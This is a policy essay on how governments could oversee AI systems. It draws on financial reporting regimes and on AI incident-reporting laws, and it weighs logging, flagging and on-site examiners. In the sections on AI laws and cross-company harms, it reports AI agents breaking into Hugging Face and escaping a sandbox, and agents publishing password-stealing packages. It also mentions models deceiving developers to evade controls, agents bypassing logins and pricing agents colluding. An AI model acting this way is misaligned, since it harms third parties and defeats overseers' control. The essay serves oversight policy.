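The UK's AI Security Institute is the best documented. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100, but the institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams. It supplements civil service pay with a "technical allowance". In its advertisement for *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 top-level salary, or nearly half.

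AI companies pay far more. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some regard the job as a tour of duty. Someone who gives up $2 million a year for £145,000 (about $195,000) takes a pay cut of about 90%. The institute has found some excellent people who will accept such a cut for a while, but it is less clear that enough would do so to review flags, which is duller work than trying to break into the newest models.

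The US center has much less money. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits, its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. METR used AI services worth 4% of that budget in six days at OpenAI.

California's AI law directs companies' reports of serious AI incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. The law doesn't specify how many people should read the reports. The office's total headcount would be a poor guide to how many people there can analyze them, since few emergency planners have been trained to interpret an AI agent's log.

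New funding does not necessarily go to this kind of work. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government announced around £600 million for defending against AI threats, with the largest part for biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic offered that program up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The credits help with computing costs, but an authority that relied on them to investigate the companies that offered them would have the same problem as METR's team.

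None of these bodies could review the flags from a billion daily conversations by hand. If 100 of the UK institute's technical staff did nothing else, they could check 4,800 flags a day, less than 5% of the total. With AI triage at its most effective, the reviews would take about 50 people, allowing for weekends, holidays and other duties. That is half the institute's technical staff, but a government could plausibly hire and train 50 reviewers at ordinary professional salaries. It would be harder to compete with company pay for the ten or so specialists who build and test the triage model, and their mistakes would affect every flag.

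## When mandated data is used and when it sits unused

Even with good software and enough analysts, regulators may not use the data they collect. They have answered important questions with some financial records and have paid for years to store others that nobody opened.

### Tracing the sellers in a pension crisis

In September 2022, a sudden fall in the price of UK government bonds, known as gilts, nearly caused a group of pension investment funds to collapse. The funds used a strategy called liability-driven investment (LDI), which aims to make the value of a pension scheme's assets rise and fall with the value of the pensions it will owe decades later. To do this cheaply, they took out short-term loans, called repos, against the gilts they owned and used the money to buy more gilts. They also used interest-rate swaps.

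Suppose a fund put in £100 million of its own money, borrowed £200 million and bought £300 million of gilts. If gilt prices fell 10%, the gilts would be worth £270 million and the fund's own stake would shrink to £70 million. Its lenders would ask for more cash as security. If the fund couldn't raise the cash in time, it would have to sell gilts, which would push prices down further and lead to more demands for cash.

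Gilt prices dropped after the British government announced large tax cuts on September 23, and on September 28 the Bank of England began buying gilts to stop prices from spiralling down. The purchases restored order, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, and the Bank had sold all the gilts by January 2023.

Bank economists then used mandated records to find out who had sold and why. Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, combined records of gilt trades, repos and swaps, and found that firms with larger repo and swap positions before the crisis sold more gilts during it. The swap records came from EMIR reports. Legal entity identifiers made it possible to follow the same firm through all three markets, as Pinter (2023) explains in *2022 Gilt Market Crisis*, a set of slides on the study. LDI investors sold £36 billion of gilts in three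 weeks, and three firms made 70% of the sales, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis*. A regulator who saw only the £36 billion total would not have known that it could reach the firms behind most of the sales by contacting just three.

Another analysis, *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023) on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, used repo and EMIR data to estimate how much cash LDI investors had to hand over as prices fell.

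Pinter's study appeared six months after the crisis and the blog post ten months after. Neither shows that the Bank used these records to decide when to step in. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, told Parliament that the evening before the Bank stepped in, fund managers had warned it that several funds were about to fail. *Pension funds foresaw margin meltdown (a decade ago)*, an article on the website Risk.net, reports that pension managers had warned since 2010 that they could not meet sudden demands for cash. Better data would have shown how large the problem had become, but officials already knew it existed.

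### Answers that came months or years later

Researchers similarly used hedge funds' reports after the fact to study March 2020, when investors rushed to sell US Treasury bonds at the start of the pandemic. Since 2012, managers of large hedge funds have had to report the funds' borrowing and investments to the SEC on the confidential Form PF. *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (Kruttli, Monin, Petrasek and colleagues, 2021) uses these forms to show that hedge funds' exposure to Treasuries had doubled in two years, to $2.4 trillion in February 2020. The funds then cut it by almost 20% in March.

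Regulators could not have relied on the form to anticipate this. Managers have 60 days after the end of each quarter to file, so the reports covering February were not due until May 30. By then the Federal Reserve had been buying Treasuries on a huge scale for more than two months. In 2023 the SEC told large hedge funds to report certain emergencies, such as very heavy losses, within 72 hours. In 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted a longer version of the routine form, but by September 2025 they had postponed its start date three times.

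The SEC has also used the CAT to build a case. In December 2022 it charged an employee of a large asset manager and a retired trader with making at least $47 million by front-running, which means trading ahead of someone else's large order. According to the SEC, the employee told the trader what the asset manager was about to buy or sell, and the trader bought or sold first. The SEC credited the CAT with helping its staff trace the trades. Finding such a pattern requires comparing the timing of two investors' orders across many days, which would be slow with records from separate brokers. One case can't show how often the CAT makes this much difference.

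| Question | Data | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Which LDI investors sold gilts, and why? | Gilt trades, repos and swaps | Study published six months later |
| How exposed were hedge funds to Treasuries? | Form PF | Study published about a year later |
| Was someone trading ahead of a large investor? | The CAT and other evidence | Charges about six years after the trading allegedly began |

Officials may have had provisional answers earlier, since studies and criminal cases take a long time to prepare. But these examples are much better evidence that trading data can explain events afterward than that it can prevent them.

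### Suspicious activity reports

American banks and many other businesses must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect that a customer's transactions involve crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022.

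Critics say the authorities ignore most suspicious activity reports (SARs). In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published an investigation based on thousands of leaked SARs, and their sources said that nobody reads most SARs. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018 and found that law enforcement had followed up on about 4% of SARs at the typical bank. Banks pay to prepare these reports, so they have a reason to publicize a low number. The figure would also miss any SAR that investigators used without contacting the bank that filed it.

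FinCEN's search counts give a very different impression. Officials searched its reports 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, and 464 agencies had access to its search tool. But when a detective searches for a name, the software checks every report, and the detective opens only those that match. A database can therefore be in constant use while most of its reports go unread.

The tax agency's criminal investigators, IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), publish more useful figures. The table, which draws on FinCEN's summary of those figures, separates cases in which the main suspect appears in a report from cases that began with a report. It also includes currency transaction reports (CTRs), which firms must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

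| Type of report | Cases whose main suspect appears in one | Cases that began with one |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 71% | 10% |
| CTR | 67% | 1% |

SARs are evidently more useful for learning about a known suspect than for finding a new one. Even the first column may exaggerate their value, because a suspect's name in a report doesn't mean the report helped. The owner of a busy restaurant, for example, could appear in dozens of CTRs for ordinary deposits. The FBI links 39% of its active investigations of complex financial crime, and 15% of those of international terrorism, to SARs or CTRs, but these links don't necessarily mean the reports helped.

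Surveys don't settle the dispute. About 1,400 people answered FinCEN's questionnaire, and 91% of those who search the data found it valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the results. Congress told the Justice Department to collect better statistics. In 2022 the GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, found that the department had left out two agencies that track some of their uses of the data. The department also had no procedure for following up on its requests for data.

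A shortage of readers can't fully explain why so many SARs go unread. At ten minutes per report, about 600 full-time reviewers could read all 4.8 million in a year, and the government could afford to hire them. Investigating what they found would cost much more, and most agencies already have more known suspects than they can pursue.

Some officials do search SARs for new cases. The IRS leads or takes part in SAR review teams in 94 judicial districts, where investigators from several agencies meet regularly, pick out promising reports and assign each one to an agency. The teams seized assets worth $385 million over three years, or about $1.4 million per district per year. The IRS doesn't say how much the teams cost, or how much of the assets other investigators would have found anyway.

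### Cash reports that few people open

The GAO has measured the use of cash reports much more carefully. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Older reports were only slightly more likely to have been opened. By the end of the period, agencies had opened 7.6% of the reports from 2014.

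The 5.4% could be too high, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, and the portal counts them all as opened. It could also be too low, because the portal doesn't count a report when an investigator reads only the main details on the search results page, and some agencies keep their own copies. When the GAO added several agencies' internal systems to the count for 2023, the share opened that year was still below 3%.

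Almost every agency with direct access nevertheless uses CTRs. In the GAO's survey, which 60% of agencies answered, 91% called them important and 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation. But only 13% tracked their use of the reports, and of the 23 agencies that described how they did so, two measured results such as convictions. IRS-CI, an exception, traced about 35 new cases a year to CTRs, or roughly one for every half a million reports filed.

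The share is low partly because the Treasury has not updated the $10,000 threshold it set in 1972. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. According to the GAO, an inflation-adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014.

Raising the threshold to eliminate those reports would also remove many that investigators use. The IRS says the typical CTR in its criminal investigations involved about $12,000 to $12,500, so the higher threshold would eliminate at least half of them. The loss might still be tolerable, because about 90% of agencies told the GAO that they could have used SARs instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. The GAO recommended that FinCEN find ways to reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

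### Did the CAT cuts remove waste?

When the exchanges proposed cuts to the CAT in December 2025, they had to explain which parts regulators could do without. The SEC published their explanations, which give an unusually detailed account of what regulators had and had not been using.

| Output | Evidence of use | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Early links between events | The exchanges worked from the final version | Available on request |
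| Earlier copies of corrected data | No use by the exchanges in five years | Deleted after 15 days |
| Orders that exchanges rejected | No regulatory use by the exchanges | Exchanges stopped reporting them |
| Options dealers' quotes | Very rare use by the exchanges' regulatory staff | Deleted after six months |
| Online query tool | 38,028 requests from January to November 2025 | Withdrawn |

The early links were ready at 9 p.m. on T+1, more than three days before the final ones. The exchanges saw little point in the early links because the final ones include firms' corrections. They wanted to let only senior SEC officers request an early run. The SEC refused to let the exchanges decide which of its staff could request one, and it gave the exchanges' own regulatory staff the same right in case they needed it.

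The query tool, by contrast, was being used. Officials searched by filling in a web form about 165 times per trading day, and each request cost around $60 to $85 in cloud fees. The SEC and the exchanges agreed to drop the tool because they had other ways to reach the same data. One remaining tool lets analysts write their own queries, and another copies data in bulk. The SEC had also built its own version of the web tool, and the exchanges had either done the same or used another exchange's, so the CAT's tool was a duplicate. However, officials who can't write queries now depend on whatever their own agency has built.

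The exchanges help pay for the CAT, so they have a financial reason to call data useless. They also use the data differently from the SEC, because they mainly police their own members while the SEC also studies whole markets. The SEC doesn't pay for the CAT, so its agreement that nobody had used the earlier copies after nearly five years is more persuasive.

The SEC was less convinced by the exchanges' proposal to stop re-processing late data altogether, although only 0.07% of events needed it. In its March 2026 order, the SEC replied that even a small number of broken links could distort an analysis if they affected the trades under study. It kept the quarterly re-processing, although ending it would have saved a further $1.5 million to $2 million a year. In the first ten months of 2025, 94% of firms' corrections and repairs arrived after T+60.

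The strongest evidence that the cuts could weaken enforcement is about old data. The exchanges asked to delete most records after three years, noting that only 2% of requests through the query tool were for older records. But that count leaves out the other two tools, and the CAT's operator can't see how regulators use data they copy in bulk. The SEC wrote that its staff need older records for examinations, enforcement and economic research, and that it generally has five years to bring a fraud case. It approved the deletion anyway, because officials can save copies in advance or ask firms for their records.

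As a cheaper compromise, the SEC had earlier planned for the CAT to move records to slow, inexpensive storage after three years and delete them after five. The exchanges estimate that the full deletion saves only $1.6 million to $2.2 million a year more than this plan, or a little over 1% of the 2026 budget. SIFMA asked the SEC to consider such storage, partly because its members would otherwise have to answer more requests for old records. The SEC expected no significant increase in requests.

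Most of the cuts therefore seem to remove waste, but the three-year limit probably weakens enforcement a little. The alleged front-running scheme lasted about six years. If the SEC discovered a similar scheme today, the CAT would contain only the second half, unless somebody had saved the earlier data.

### Car defects and deleted posts

American carmakers must send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regular reports of deaths, injuries, complaints and repairs that might point to a defect. General Motors sold millions of cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Carmakers sorted the problems in these reports into about two dozen broad categories, none specific to ignition switches. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating why airbags were failing in one of the models, but a review panel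 saw no clear trend. NHTSA staff had overlooked a state trooper's report, already in the agency's possession, that connected a fatal crash to the switch. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that NHTSA relied on one person to do the first screening of hundreds of consumer complaints a day. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

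The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit an explanation to a public database each time they remove or restrict a user's post. The database opened in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They found that a substantial share of the data was inconsistent, that the platforms followed the required structure only in part, and that X's records had the most inconsistencies. They found some of these problems by comparing the records with the platforms' own published reports. But the database doesn't contain the posts, so researchers can count decisions but can't tell whether a particular one was right.

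### Testing six explanations for disuse

Six things might explain why data goes unused: nobody has a definite question, the data arrives too late, it is unreliable, the agency can't act on it, there are too few analysts, or the law stops agencies from sharing it. The table compares seven uses of data on all of these except sharing. Its ratings are judgments, and with so few cases they can only suggest which explanations matter most.

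| Data and purpose | Definite question | In time | Reliable enough | Power to act | Enough staff | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK trading data, to explain the 2022 crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form PF, to warn of trouble in March 2020 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No |
| SARs, to look up known suspects | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SARs, to find new suspects | Partly | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes | No | A little |
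| The CAT's early links | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Carmakers' reports, to find defects | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Too little |
| EU moderation records | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Mainly by researchers |

Mandated data sits unused mainly because nobody has a definite question to answer with it. The CAT's early links were prompt, fairly accurate and available to trained staff, but no decision at the exchanges depended on having them a few days sooner. FinCEN also runs a program that starts with a question. When investigators have a suspect, they can ask FinCEN to send the name to nearly 14,000 financial institutions, which search their own records. In fiscal 2025 investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects, and the institutions reported 64,259 matches, which went to the investigators who had asked for them. The program's weakness is that a bank can't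 search for a suspect whom no investigator has named.

A reporting delay matters only when someone could have acted on the data sooner. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps fraud victims recover money sent abroad, and its partners in other countries can freeze an account before the thief empties it. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported losses of $363 million to the program, and the partners froze half of that. The program would be nearly useless if reports took 60 days to arrive, as Form PF filings do. An authority would need similar speed to stop an AI agent in the middle of a task, but not to compare two model versions over a month.

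How reliable the data has to be depends on the question. EMIR records had many errors in 2022, but they were good enough to study huge positions at a few well-known firms. When a carmaker reported problems under a vague category, however, NHTSA could miss the defect it was looking for. Bad formats can make data useless for any question, as the CFTC found when its staff could not load the first swap reports.

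A lack of legal power only partly explains why mandated data sits unused. NHTSA could order a recall and the SEC can bring charges, but those powers help only once somebody notices the problem. Legal power may have mattered more in the pension crisis, because the Bank of England could buy gilts but didn't supervise the LDI funds, many of which were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. After the crisis, British officials worked with regulators there to make the funds hold larger reserves.

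NHTSA probably failed partly because it had too few analysts, and a shortage of investigators limits how many new cases can come from SARs. But more staff would not have created a use for the CAT's early links.

Legal barriers or a simple lack of awareness can also keep data from the people who need it. The Dodd-Frank Act at first required foreign regulators to promise to cover certain legal costs before they could see American swap data. Many couldn't legally make that promise, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2015. In 2020 the GAO found that police agencies without direct access to FinCEN's reports might not know the reports existed. FinCEN had no written procedure for identifying which of these agencies would benefit from using the reports more.

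An AI authority could test for most of these problems before it collects any data. In the Lisbon booking example, it might specify that a consumer-protection official will compare overspending rates each month and open an inquiry if one company's rate doubles. The authority would then know which fields it needs and how quickly. If it can't name such an official or decision for a proposed field, it should probably leave the field out.

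### The case for collecting data that nobody reads

Police and regulators reasonably argue that people may behave better because they know a report exists, even if nobody reads it. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies the GAO interviewed said criminals know about cash reports and change their behavior to avoid them.

A CTR requirement can help catch criminals who try to avoid it, because banks can report their attempts. Someone who wants to deposit $1 million in illegal cash without triggering a CTR could split it into 112 deposits of about $9,000. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime called structuring, and each deposit gives a bank another chance to notice and file a SAR. Financial firms reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023, and law enforcement opened structuring SARs in FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year for most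 of that period.

These numbers are evidence that people try to avoid the reports, but not that they launder less money. Some may use another method. The GAO relied on officials' impressions because nobody has been able to compare crime with and without the requirement. The argument also doesn't justify the current threshold. With a threshold of $72,880, the same person would need only 14 deposits, which would be easier to hide, but firms would file at least 90% fewer reports about everyone else.

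AI companies might likewise be more careful if they knew that officials could inspect their records. The effect would be weaker on users who intend harm, because they could switch to a downloadable model whose use isn't reported to anyone. Companies could respond by logging less. The threat of inspection would also deter them less once they learned that nobody checks. UBS and Goldman Sachs sent the British regulator faulty reports for almost ten years, even though both knew that it could fine them.

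The argument for keeping data so that investigators can reconstruct events later is stronger. Nobody can predict every question investigators will have, and the Bank of England's economists could study the gilt crisis only because firms had been reporting their trades long before it began. But a government doesn't have to hold the records itself for this purpose. METR's investigators reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face from transcripts that OpenAI had kept. Requiring companies to keep their logs for several years, with shared identifiers, would preserve much of the same evidence.

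Unread records may also turn out to be wrong when someone needs them, as ESMA found when it began to rely on share-trading reports. An agency that wants to use stored AI logs in an emergency should therefore have someone try to reconstruct a few ordinary tasks from them every month.

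## Which kinds of AI reporting governments could handle

The AI reporting laws in force in December 2026 mostly require incident reports, which are short enough for a small office to read. These laws have produced very few publicly known reports, partly because legislators defined an incident narrowly.

### Reporting duties in force and pending

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
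|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities, or the AI Office for some companies | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or the police and similar agencies in urgent cases | In force since January 2026 |
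| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027 |

For general-purpose models, the EU reporting deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The AI Act requires only a report "without undue delay".

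According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They now start in December 2027 for systems such as software that screens job applicants, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The incident-reporting duty is presumably postponed too, since it applies only to high-risk systems.

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The penalties are small for the companies involved. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Both states count a developer as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year,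 so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers of the most powerful models join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over information on request. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined another possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. That law would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside the companies. Both plans would give officials access to models and records without setting up a monitoring feed.

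### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the laws

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about six months after California's law took effect. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

California's law covers four kinds of incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control over a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object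 that a government often can't judge such a risk without the information a report would give it.

California would not have learned much from a report anyway, because a report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Officials would not necessarily have learned how the agents escaped or how long OpenAI took to notice.

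OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it's unclear whether the Act required this. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. The Act also mostly covers models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The case for reporting was clearer because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part. Companies might not report a similar break-in by unreleased models alone.

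In an earlier incident in May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a library of free software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Neither the EU nor California seems to have published a count of filings, and the Hugging Face report is the only one that public sources clearly identify. California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual summary by January 1, 2027. The state's page for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no summary in early December. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because the thresholds are so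 high that a company could comply and have nothing to report.

The AI Office has at least followed up. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews article, says the office asked about the Hugging Face break-in and a similar incident at Anthropic after finding the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient. What the office did with the answers is not public.

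California is trying to fix its law. In September the governor signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directs state agencies to recommend a broader definition of an incident. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, also asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). LawAI, a legal think tank, proposes requiring companies to report certain events even if they cause no harm, including autonomous cyberattacks and cases where a model gets around its developer's controls. The proposal would also let the emergency office demand records and testimony, and would require companies to preserve evidence for five years.

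### Comparing the five levels

The trouble with California's law is a failure at the definition stage. The other kinds of AI reporting would probably fail first at other stages. The table gives judgments based on the record of financial market reporting.

| Level | What an agency would receive | What it could detect | What it would miss | Stage likely to fail first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Every request, action and reply | Almost any failure the company recorded, including new kinds | Downloadable models, and events nobody logged | Collection, because of privacy law |
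| Flagged events | Runs that a monitor scored above a threshold | Known kinds of misconduct, with some evidence | New kinds, and anything below the threshold | Analysis, because of false alarms |
| Aggregate statistics | Monthly counts by product and model version | Trends in common faults | Causes and rare dangers | Correction, because a total doesn't show what is missing from it |
| Incident reports | Written accounts of serious failures | Severe or surprising failures that the company noticed | Failures it didn't notice or didn't think it had to report | Definition |
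| Records on request | The logs of a task that an official asks about | The cause of a known event | Events nobody knew to ask about | Storage, if the company deleted the log |

Privacy law would probably prevent European governments, and perhaps the US government, from collecting full logs of the public's conversations with AI, and reading them all would be very expensive. But an agency could collect full logs from AI agents that work for the government, because as the customer it can require them in its contracts. Its staff would learn to handle these logs before demanding them from anyone else.

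Governments could handle flagged events if companies sent only serious cases that their own staff had confirmed. If ten companies each sent 20 confirmed cases a day and each case took an hour to check, the agency would need about 55 analysts. But companies might protect themselves by sending every doubtful case too. Banks have the same incentive with suspicious activity reports, since a regulator may punish a missing report but is unlikely to punish an unnecessary one.

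Monthly statistics take the least work to receive. An official could put a year of totals from five companies in a spreadsheet. Ranking the companies by these totals would be a mistake at first, because each uses its own monitors and definitions. Comparing a company's totals with its own earlier ones is safer, if the company reports every change to its monitor. The agency would also need some way to check the totals, such as test accounts.

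Incident reports need more skilled work per page than flags do, but far fewer people. Suppose ten companies each file 50 reports a year, and an analyst spends 40 hours on each report. That is 20,000 hours a year, or the work of about 15 people. If a broader law brought in 100 times as many reports, including near misses, about 13 people could still give each one a 20-minute first reading. The agency would then have to choose which few hundred to investigate.

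California's emergency office could reach this size, though it would have to hire specialists. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out California's law, identifies how to sort incident information as one of the main decisions the state still has to make. One of its writers has since joined the office, so it has at least one person who knows the field.

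Records on request suit investigators who already know that something happened. The AI Office's information requests are an early example. This approach works only if companies keep the right logs for long enough. It works well alongside incident reports, since a short report can alert officials to an event and they can then use the logs to find out what caused it.

### The Stanford proposal for adverse-event reporting

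Medicine and aviation have used incident reports for decades. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford University, calls this adverse-event reporting. It reviews 21 studies of American reporting systems and compares 11 systems to see what an AI version should copy.

A law would have to specify which events to report, what a report contains, who files it and when, who may see it, the penalties, and the protections for those who report. Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports from developers for a narrow set of severe events, and voluntary reports from users and other businesses for the rest. They warn that broad or vague rules produce many poor reports. They also want rules that expire or are reviewed regularly.

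They would also use existing channels where possible. A hospital would report a faulty AI diagnosis to the FDA, and an airline would report an AI failure through the aviation system. The reports would reach people who know the subject, but someone would have to notice when the same model caused trouble in both medicine and aviation. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter brief by three of the same authors, argues that such a system doesn't necessarily need a new agency or massive new spending. That seems right for receiving reports, but investigating them is expensive, as METR's work on Hugging Face showed.

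Governments could start narrow and still avoid the complaint that California's law is too narrow by requiring reports of a few events that are easy to recognize, such as an agent entering an outside computer system without permission. California's law is limited to events with extreme consequences, or to deception whose significance is hard to judge. A rule based on easily recognized events would give a company's lawyers less to argue about, and the state would learn about problems before anyone died.

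### Under-reporting

Critics object that companies will not report their own failures, and experience in medicine supports them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that in the typical study, 94% of harmful drug reactions went unreported. Most of the reporting systems relied on busy doctors, who had less to gain or lose from a report than an AI company has.

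Companies sometimes don't know that an incident has happened. OpenAI said it learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Mission Local, however, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. A strict reporting deadline is of little use if it starts only when the company notices the incident. LawAI therefore wants developers to be required to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents.

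Under-reporting can also make the more honest company look worse. If Company A has 10 incidents and reports nine, while Company B has 40 and reports eight, A looks slightly more dangerous in the public record. OpenAI has disclosed an unusual number of incidents, including the six in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. This alone doesn't show that its models are the least safe.

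People harmed by an agent can provide a second set of reports. California's portal already accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could compare these with a company's reports to estimate how much the company leaves out, as regulators can with two banks' trade reports. However, victims may not know whose agent attacked them.

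Protection from punishment may encourage reporting more than heavier fines would. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration then generally doesn't suspend their licenses over the mistake, unless it was deliberate or caused an accident. Herbosch suggests a softer version for the EU, with the AI Office presuming that companies act in good faith if they report all their incidents. A company that reports an incident should still pay for the damage, but it could reasonably get a lower fine than one that hid the same incident.

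### Resident examiners

Bank supervisors also gather information on site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stations examiners inside the largest ones. The examiners read internal reports, question staff and look through files, and most of the data stays in the bank. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies would use a similar method.

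Placing six examiners at each of five companies would cost about $7.5 million a year, at $250,000 per examiner. The examiners could check whether anyone responds to a monitor's alerts, and they could draw their own sample of logs before the company could select one. With legal powers, they could also set their own dates and questions, which METR's investigators could not do.

On-site examiners can still miss problems. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012, when the trader known as the London Whale ran up his losses. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the positions out of some reports, and that the OCC had failed to follow up on repeated breaches of risk limits that the bank did report.

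Examiners may also find problems that nobody fixes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve said supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners of AI companies would need a way to impose deadlines, and perhaps to restrict a model's use when a company missed them.

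Examiners who work beside a company's staff for years may adopt the staff's views or hope for a job there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, generally moves them after seven years at most. AI examiners should probably move sooner, because AI companies could offer them high salaries.

Bank supervisors also conduct horizontal reviews, in which one team examines the same issue at several banks. AI supervisors could use this method to compare how five companies handle agents that try to bypass a login. It would work for slow comparisons, but an examiner at one company would not see that a suspicious task had continued at another.

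### Harms that no single company can see

This gap is the best reason for a broader feed. An attacker could ask one company's model to map a hospital's computer network, another's to write software that unlocks files, and a third's to draft an email from the hospital's director. Each request could have an innocent explanation.

Suppose one user in a million is planning such an attack, and each of the three requests is 30 times as common among attackers as among other users. A company that sees one request should put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 33,000, which is too low to justify a review. If the requests are independent among innocent users, someone who sees all three can multiply the odds by 30 three times and get a chance of about 1 in 38, which is well worth an analyst's time. The requests would not be fully independent, though, since a professional who tests hospitals' security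 might make all three.

Financial regulators built the CAT partly for the same reason. Agents from different companies may also cause harm together without any attacker. For example, shopping sites' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high. No incident report would cover this if each agent had followed its instructions.

But to link the three requests, the government would need a code tied to each user's identity, which would also let it track millions of innocent people across companies. The attacker could avoid this tracking with a stolen identity or a downloadable model, so the feed would work worst against the people it was meant to catch. A leak or a vindictive official could also do great harm to innocent users.

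This objection is strong enough, at least on present evidence, to rule out a feed of people's conversations. It is much weaker against a feed of agents' actions in the outside world, which could show, without naming any shoppers, whether pricing agents are raising prices together.

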